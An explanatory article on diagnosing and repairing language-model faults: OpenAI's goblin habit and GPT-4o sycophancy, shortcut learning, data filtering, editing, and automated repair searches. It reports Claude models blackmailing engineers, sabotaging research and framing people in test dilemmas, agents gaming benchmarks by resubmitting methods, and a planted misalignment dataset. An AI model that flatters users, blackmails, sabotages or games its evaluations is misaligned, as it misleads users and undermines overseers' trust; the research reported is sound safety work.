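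OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. Employees who tried the model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* describes how Jakub Pachocki, who leads OpenAI's research, asked the model to draw a unicorn out of text characters and got something more like a goblin. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt that forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and various other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request (quoted in Willison, 2026). The instruction suppresses the habit without changing the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command for users who want to remove the instruction.

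The instruction became public before the explanation did, so outsiders tried to work out the cause themselves. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports how five GPT models answered a few short questions, each asked ten times. Asked for a creature starting with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. A question about fantasy and adventure produced two mentions of goblins in 50 responses. The post treats these results as evidence against a training artefact and leans towards the idea that coding personas bring out the habit.

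Tests of this size can miss a rare habit. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its responses, ten attempts will produce none 90% of the time. A one-word answer is also too short to contain a metaphor. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also quotes LMArena, which had plotted the creature words in GPT models' responses on its own site and confirmed the phenomenon. The site doesn't use the Codex instruction, so its data independently support OpenAI's counts.

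OpenAI has since begun to publish reports of odd behaviour sooner. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes a September 2026 framework under which the company releases such reports even if it has not fully explained or fixed the problem.

### The update that flattered users

The GPT-4o investigation a year earlier was much shorter. OpenAI finished releasing an update on April 25, 2025, and by Sunday the 27th it was clear that something was wrong. The model praised users too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

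OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later, gives a more complicated explanation. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

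Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but such changes can be harmful in combination. Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores an honest answer 3 points higher than a flattering one, and three changes reduce this lead by 1, 1 and 1.5 points. After any one or two of the changes, the honest answer still scores higher. After all three, the flattering answer scores half a point higher. The three changes cause the problem together, and undoing any one of them would fix it.

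Restoring the old version showed that the flattery came from the update, but not which part of the update caused it. To find out, OpenAI would have had to train versions of the model with different combinations of the changes, which for three changes means eight versions. OpenAI reports no such experiment, and its evidence about individual changes is thin. For example, it had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

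### Why the checks missed the flattery

The checks OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model did not include a test for sycophancy. The update's results on other automated tests looked good, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision.

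The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. If people rate an assistant higher when it agrees with them, flattery will look like an improvement in such a test.

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants. Those who received validating advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict with another person, but they preferred and trusted the validating assistants more.

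OpenAI researchers found a similar preference in a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices to score responses. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write grading instructions in plain words. A second language model used the instructions to choose between two responses, and the first learned to make those choices match the reward model's. For a reward model trained on the choices of people similar to ChatGPT's users, the instructions favoured responses that accepted the user's premise and confirmed it confidently, and those that gave concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" came with them. For a reward model trained on the choices of experts who knew OpenAI's policies, the instructions put more weight on accuracy.

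Sodhi and colleagues link the first set of preferences to the GPT-4o failure. Their result makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible, but they don't show that the reward used in April 2025 had the same preferences. The instructions for the first group matched the reward model's preferences only about 76% of the time, so they leave out some of what it rewards. The two groups saw different prompts and responses, which could explain part of the difference between them.

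### Finding habits without looking inside the model

Neither investigation, as OpenAI describes it, examined the model's internals. The goblin team counted words, compared slices and looked at reward scores. The GPT-4o team relied on test results, user feedback, testers' impressions and its knowledge of what had changed. (Dupre la Tour and Mossing's search for latents behind undesirable validation came later.)

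Counting mentions works well for goblins because a simple text search finds them. Wu and colleagues point out that counting doesn't work for sycophancy. An assistant can flatter someone without using a stock phrase, or use one while disagreeing. Identifying sycophancy requires comparing what the model endorsed with what the situation justified.

Language models can now do some of this reading. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used OpenAI's models to look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and to judge whether the assistant had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The models then grouped the problems they found. In one conversation, the assistant ended almost every message with the same offer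 for eight turns, until the user asked it to stop.

Unlike searching for a word like "goblin", this method doesn't require anyone to name the habit in advance. However, it starts from users whose mood gets worse. Sheahan found that the judges could identify some problems users hadn't noticed, but a conversation may never reach a judge if flattery keeps the user happy.

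## Why is a diagnosis hard to turn into a repair?

OpenAI found the reward that favoured mentions of goblins only after GPT-5.5 had started training, and that model still learned to mention them. Finding the reward earlier would not have guaranteed a successful repair, because a repair can damage something that worked, and a fault may have other sources that nobody has diagnosed.

Each kind of diagnosis suggests its own repair:

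| Diagnosis | Repair | What it needs | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does badly on a slice. | Collect more data from the slice, or give its examples more weight. | A record of which examples belong to the slice | Accuracy on everyone else |
| The model has learned the right features but gives a shortcut too much weight. | Retrain only the last layer, on balanced data. | A balanced dataset, including cases where the shortcut misleads | Accuracy on ordinary cases |
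| The model relies on a known feature. | Penalize that reliance during training. | Someone to mark the feature in the training inputs | Legitimate uses of the feature |
| Certain examples teach the fault. | Delete or rewrite them and retrain. | A correct list of examples and the budget to retrain | Whatever else those examples taught |
| A component computes the faulty output. | Edit or ablate it. | Access to the weights | The component's other functions |

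### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, in which a small slice hardly counts. The worst-group objective minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over g of (1 ÷ n_g) × Σ loss

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, g for a group and n_g for its number of examples. The sum runs over those examples.

Suppose a change to the invented X-ray classifier would cut its error rate on the clinic's 500 pneumonia patients from 24% to 14%, but raise it from 7.2% to 8% for the other 9,500 patients. The classifier would make 50 fewer errors on the pneumonia patients and about 80 more on the others. The overall error rate would rise, so training to minimize that rate would not produce this change. Training with the worst-group objective could, because the highest group error rate would fall from 24% to 14%.

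The usual way to train for this objective is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). It gives each group a weight, increases the weights of the groups with the highest losses after every step, and minimizes the weighted sum of the group losses.

Retraining only the last layer takes less compute than retraining the whole network. Developers keep the network's embeddings and relearn only how to combine them into a prediction. This works if the embeddings already contain the right information in a usable form.

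Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, measured what such repairs cost. They made pictures of city cars, such as sedans, and country cars, such as trucks. Each car stood in front of a city or country background, next to an object such as a fire plug or a cow. In the training pictures, the background matched the car 95% of the time, and so did the object. Both failed to match in only 0.25% of the pictures. These are the results when the training methods had labels for both shortcuts:

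| Training method | Accuracy on pictures like the training data | Accuracy when neither background nor object matches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 75.2% |
| A separate output layer for each combination of shortcuts | 89.0% | 89.4% |
| Discarding pictures until all groups are the same size | 71.1% | 64.8% |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced data | 89.7% | 44.5% |

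Every repair raised accuracy on the mismatched pictures and lowered it on the ordinary ones. Discarding pictures lowered it the most, probably because every group had to be cut to the size of the smallest, which left about 1% of the data. Retraining the last layer helped least, which suggests that the embeddings themselves depended too heavily on the shortcuts.

### Why fixing one shortcut can strengthen another

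Developers often know about only one of a model's shortcuts, and repairing that one can make another worse. When Li and colleagues trained a model with group DRO, using labels for the background alone, the loss of accuracy on pictures with a mismatched background shrank from 14.6 percentage points to 4.2. But the loss on pictures with a mismatched object grew from 11.3 points to 26.9. With labels for the object alone, the opposite happened. Retraining the last layer had a smaller side effect but did less to fix the known shortcut.

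The worst-group objective can't prevent a classifier from switching from one shortcut to another. Suppose the groups are the four combinations of car and background. A classifier that uses only the background gets every picture wrong in two of the groups, so the objective penalizes it heavily. A classifier that uses only the other shortcut, the object, is right 95% of the time in all four groups. Switching to it therefore raises worst-group accuracy from 0% to 95%, which looks like an excellent repair.

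Some methods try to work without labels. JTT (Just Train Twice) trains one model briefly, then trains a second model with more weight on the pictures the first got wrong, assuming those pictures lack the shortcut. After one pass through the data, the first model's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time, so JTT mainly corrected for the background and increased reliance on the object. After two passes, both figures were about 71%, and JTT reduced reliance on the object but increased reliance on the background.

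The evidence from natural photos is weaker. In the large photo collection ImageNet, many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark. Adding a watermark to test pictures raised one network's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. After training meant to reduce reliance on texture, the gain was 36 points. But ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons, so the six-point difference is only three pictures.

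Li and colleagues' remedy trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered picture, such as one with a swapped background, and another classifier sets each layer's weight. It reached 96.7% on ordinary car pictures and 90.8% when neither shortcut matched. It doesn't require labels for individual pictures, but the developers have to know what kinds of shortcut exist and how to alter them. For language models, the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) lists interactions between shortcuts as a problem for future research, and a harder one when the shortcuts are unknown.

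### Penalties and human feedback

If the developers know that the classifier shouldn't use the marker, they can outline it in the training images and add a penalty to the loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ × Σ (gradient for each outlined pixel)²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) reviews several methods, including RRR ("right for the right reasons"), which uses this kind of penalty. Like a gradient heat map, the penalty can miss a fully bright marker because the marker's gradient may be zero even if the classifier depends on it entirely.

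Another method, CAIPI, adds altered copies of a training example to the data. The copies keep the label but have random content in place of the irrelevant part, so the model learns to ignore that part. CAIPI works with any kind of model, but developers need to be able to change the irrelevant part without changing the correct answer.

Both methods depend on people to identify what is irrelevant. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviews 15 studies that used feedback on explanations to repair language-processing models. In one, crowd workers looked at ten explanations from a classifier of newsgroup posts and picked out words that shouldn't have mattered. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. They did this three times, and the classifier did better on new data after each round.

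In another study, people judged which features inside a network were relevant, and the researchers disabled the irrelevant ones and retrained the rest. This worked better for an obvious fault (gender bias in an abusive-language detector) than for a subtle one (differences between reviews of different types of product).

The review gives little reason to expect similar results from large models. Only two of the studies used pretrained language models, and four used simulated feedback. Real feedback is incomplete because people concentrate on the few features that surprise them most. Laypeople are also bad at judging how much weight a feature should have, and correcting predictions one at a time can make the model worse overall.

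EluciDebug, an email sorter that Teso and colleagues describe, showed users how much weight each word carried for each category and let them change those weights directly. Users understood the sorter better and adapted it to their needs faster. But it used a simple model whose weights correspond to recognizable words, unlike most weights in a neural network.

Users' impressions are also a poor measure of whether a repair has worked. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite a study in which giving feedback lowered people's trust in a system and their estimate of its accuracy, whether or not the system had improved.

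### When deleting examples changes nothing

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported on the Alignment Forum that removing the examples apparently responsible for a behaviour often makes no difference. They wanted to know whether developers could control what a chatbot learns by filtering its fine-tuning data.

They started with a version of OLMo 3 7B that Ai2 had not yet fine-tuned as an assistant. They then fine-tuned it on 25,000 examples, about 1% of the data that Ai2 uses for this stage. To save compute, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, and left the original weights unchanged. They chose seven behaviours that differed between the models before and after fine-tuning:

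- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards politically liberal answers
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, the researchers scored all 25,000 examples with several attribution methods: EK-FAC, a probe, a comparison of activations, and a language-model judge that read every example. They removed the 10% with the highest scores, retrained the model and graded its answers to 100 questions. They repeated this with the top 25%, and compared each result with the result of removing the same number of examples at random.

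Filtering worked only for refusal. For the other behaviours, removing the top-ranked 10% of examples generally did no better than removing random ones, and even removing 25% had little effect. For instance, only 50 examples, about 0.2% of the total, contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". The filter removed 2,500 examples, enough to include all 50, but the retrained model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before.

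The model retrained after filtering with the probe cited ethical frameworks less often, but this was not a targeted repair. The retraining had gone badly, and the model's behavior on all the other measures was also like that of the model before fine-tuning.

Rosser and Lee also tried rewriting the examples. They removed the symbols that mark bold text from all the training data, but the share of answers with bold text didn't fall.

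In another experiment, they fine-tuned the model only on coding problems or only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviours still appeared, although bold text and validation of feelings were less common, but refusal did not increase. Refusals returned when they added the examples with the highest refusal scores to the coding problems, which is good evidence that those examples teach the model to refuse. This fits with Goodfire having reduced harmful responses by filtering preference pairs.

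### The same methods on a planted fault

The failure wasn't simply due to useless attribution methods. Rosser and Lee tested them on a planted fault by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model broadly misaligned, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then removed 6,000 examples:

| Examples removed | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned responses after retraining |
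|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Comparison of activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

EK-FAC removed more of the risky examples than the comparison of activations did, but left twice as much misalignment. A method can therefore find more members of a planted group yet miss more of the ones that matter most, although repeated training runs would be needed to rule out chance.

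The planted fault was easy to remove because it came from one set of documents that all gave bad financial advice, and the judge only had to recognize that. The documents that lead a chatbot to present both sides of an issue, if they exist, have no such obvious property in common.

Rosser and Lee suspect that coding problems can make a model more liberal mainly because they make it act like an assistant, and the assistants in its earlier training data were liberal. OLMo 3's previous training stage already included conversations with assistants, so the model may have learned several assistant personas there, each combining many habits. Fine-tuning on almost any assistant data would then bring out a whole persona.

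To check this, they began the earlier model's response with "Okay," or counted only the responses that were usable answers from an assistant. Either step brought the earlier model's results closer to the fine-tuned model's. The gap closed completely for some behaviours, but some of it remained for bold text, refusal and validating feelings.

The persona explanation therefore doesn't account for everything. Fine-tuning apparently did teach the model to validate feelings, yet filtering couldn't remove the behaviour. Rosser and Lee also hypothesise that fine-tuning teaches such behaviours through weak signals spread across all the data. When they started from a version of OLMo 3 without the intermediate stage, filtering reduced the validation of feelings somewhat more. This supports the idea that the earlier data matter, but the models that showed less of a behaviour were often worse at acting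 as assistants in general.

The experiment was also small. Only 49% of the fine-tuned model's responses counted as usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for Ai2's published model. An adapter trained on 1% of the data may bring out existing behaviours more than it adds new ones, so filtering could work better in a full training run. Rosser and Lee chose the behaviours by hand, and their 100 questions per behaviour could be too few to detect small effects. Still, Bhalla and colleagues had the same problem with fan fiction, which persisted after they removed the matching preference pairs.

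### Why a fact's location need not be the best place to edit it

Editing a component avoids retraining on filtered data, and it seems natural to edit the part that stores the fault. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested that assumption with 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching:

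1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of". It gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" and run it again. The probability falls to 0.1%.
3. Keep the noise, but restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers.
4. Calculate how much of the lost probability returns:

tracing effect = (restored − noised) ÷ (original − noised)

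If restoring layers 4 to 8 brought the probability back to 46.2%, for instance, the tracing effect would be 46.1 ÷ 92.2 = 0.5.

The researchers then used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights in one layer, to make the model give a chosen false answer. They repeated the edit at nine layers and measured how close the new answer's probability came to 100%. Tracing was a poor guide to where edits would work. In layer 6, where developers normally apply ROME to this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

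ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for location to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, so location had much more to explain, but the tracing effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

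One possible reason is that each layer adds its results to a running total. Suppose layer 12 adds 3 points to the score for "Seattle". An edit in layer 6 that adds 5 points to "Rome" changes the answer, even though layer 12 still adds its 3 points. Causal tracing shows where the model carries the fact, but a developer needs to know where an edit can override it. Hase and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. They tested only short factual prompts, so other kinds of behaviour may differ.

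Overriding a fact leaves the original in the model, and another question may bring it out. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that location does help if developers find the layers that look up a fact about a person, rather than the later components that turn the fact into an answer. Methods such as causal tracing tend to find the later components because they measure effects on the final answer.

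Researchers edited three language models to associate athletes with the wrong sports, training only the lookup layers, only the components found by causal tracing, or the whole model. All the edits used the same kind of prompt, and the researchers then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about the sports. When they edited individual athletes, the new answers carried over well to the multiple-choice questions only if they had trained the lookup layers, which gave accuracy more than 40 percentage points higher than either alternative.

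The researchers also retrained each edited model on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. The test was informative for only one of their tasks. When they edited models to assign a new sport to all the players of one sport, most choices of components worked about equally well. Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing often works no better than updating the whole model.

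*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that whether tracing identifies the best layers to edit also depends on the model. It examined LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in missing words in a text instead of always writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with the largest tracing effects were also the best ones to edit (a correlation of 0.98). In Dream, edits worked across a much wider range of layers, and the correlation was 0.33. These correlations are across layers, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing predicts the best layer for each individual fact.

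### A successful edit can mislead about the source

If edits in many places can override a fault, a successful edit doesn't show that the developers found the fault's source. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, demonstrated this with edits meant to make the language model Alpaca 7B more truthful. They used probes to choose the 16 of its 1,024 heads whose activations best distinguished true from false answers. Adding a "truthful" direction to those heads made the model's answers more truthful and informative. The same procedure worked much worse on 16 random sets of heads, which looks like strong evidence that the chosen heads are special.

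But the procedure used the same activations to choose the heads and calculate the direction, so it may have given the random heads a poor edit. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The random heads now often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the result of training all the heads. When 24 randomly picked heads were each trained alone, five worked about as well as training all the heads, and none of the five had a high probe score.

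Many edits will make a model more truthful, which is good news for a developer who wants only that. But to find out where the fault lies, a developer has to give a matched random control an equally good edit. Otherwise, the comparison measures the quality of the edit as well as the choice of components.

### Repairs that fit only the test

A repair can also suppress the behaviour in the test without changing what the model does elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Anthropic. In fictional dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed engineers, sabotaged a competitor's research or framed someone for a crime. The team attributed this mainly to a gap in the model's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas in the tests the model acted on its own, using tools.

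Training the model on about 10,000 dilemmas very similar to the tests, using only responses in which it behaved well, reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses with an instruction that encouraged the model to discuss its ethics and values, and removed the instruction before training. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

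A different dataset worked just as well with a 28th of the text. It consists of conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and asks for advice, and the model gives a thoughtful answer. The examples are quite unlike the tests because the model isn't the one tempted to misbehave. The model trained on them also scored better on a broader, automated assessment of its behaviour than the models trained on near-copies of the tests.

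The quality of the answers mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the danger of a narrow repair. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like those in the blackmail tests, and its rate of blackmail in those tests fell almost to zero. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A developer who relied on the blackmail tests would have missed this problem. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is less reliable than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

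Other experiments support the team's diagnosis. Adding descriptions of tools to the chats used in safety training substantially reduced misbehaviour, even though the tools didn't help with the requests. In another test, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

### Searching for repairs automatically

Developers who can measure a failure well may be able to search for a repair without a detailed diagnosis. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a search of this kind by AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten well-characterized failures, including deception, sycophancy and social bias, in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one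 for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and built on each other's results for up to 48 hours.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is only 43%. Using the geometric mean therefore discourages repairs that fit only one test. An automatic check also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

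The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). They closed 82% for deception and 60% for social bias. All ten also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

The agents' best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers. But the comparison favored the agents, which tried 44 to 221 methods per failure, while the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results.

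Trying so many methods encourages overfitting and cheating. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a higher score, and others built training data that imitated the benchmark. To reduce the risk of overfitting, the researchers also had an AI auditor test the best methods in open-ended conversations that weren't used to select them.

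These results show that developers can reduce many known failures without tracing them to a training example or a component. They still need good benchmarks, which don't exist for a fault that nobody has recognized. Anthropic adds that the audits are only a proxy for behaviour in real use, and that it did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

### Testing a repair

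Whatever the repair, developers can check it in four steps, deciding beforehand what result would count as success:

1. **Fresh data from the slice.** Select new cases by the slice's description and run the old and new models on the same ones. Suppose the X-ray classifier's misses fall from 12 to 7 among 50 new pneumonia patients from the clinic, because it now catches eight that it used to miss and misses three that it used to catch. If the repair did nothing, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 23% of the time. With ten times as many patients and the same proportions, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. For a chatbot, the new cases should include other formats and situations, since multiple-choice questions exposed weak edits and unfamiliar scenarios exposed Claude Sonnet 4.5.
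2. **Other slices.** The classifier may catch more pneumonia at the clinic simply because it flags more people there, so the developers also need to count false alarms among the clinic's healthy patients. They should then test groups defined by other possible shortcuts, such as the make of scanner, in case the model has switched to one of those.
3. **General ability.** Measure overall accuracy, or a language model's knowledge and skills, and check that its answers are still readable. A test of bias alone would not have revealed the damage that Voria and colleagues' ablations did to one model.
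4. **A matched random control.** Delete the same number of random examples, or edit the same number of random components with equal care, and repeat this several times. In Rosser and Lee's planted test, removing the examples chosen by EK-FAC lowered misalignment by 6.6 percentage points. Removing random examples lowered it by 4.8, so choosing them with EK-FAC accounted for less than two points of the improvement.
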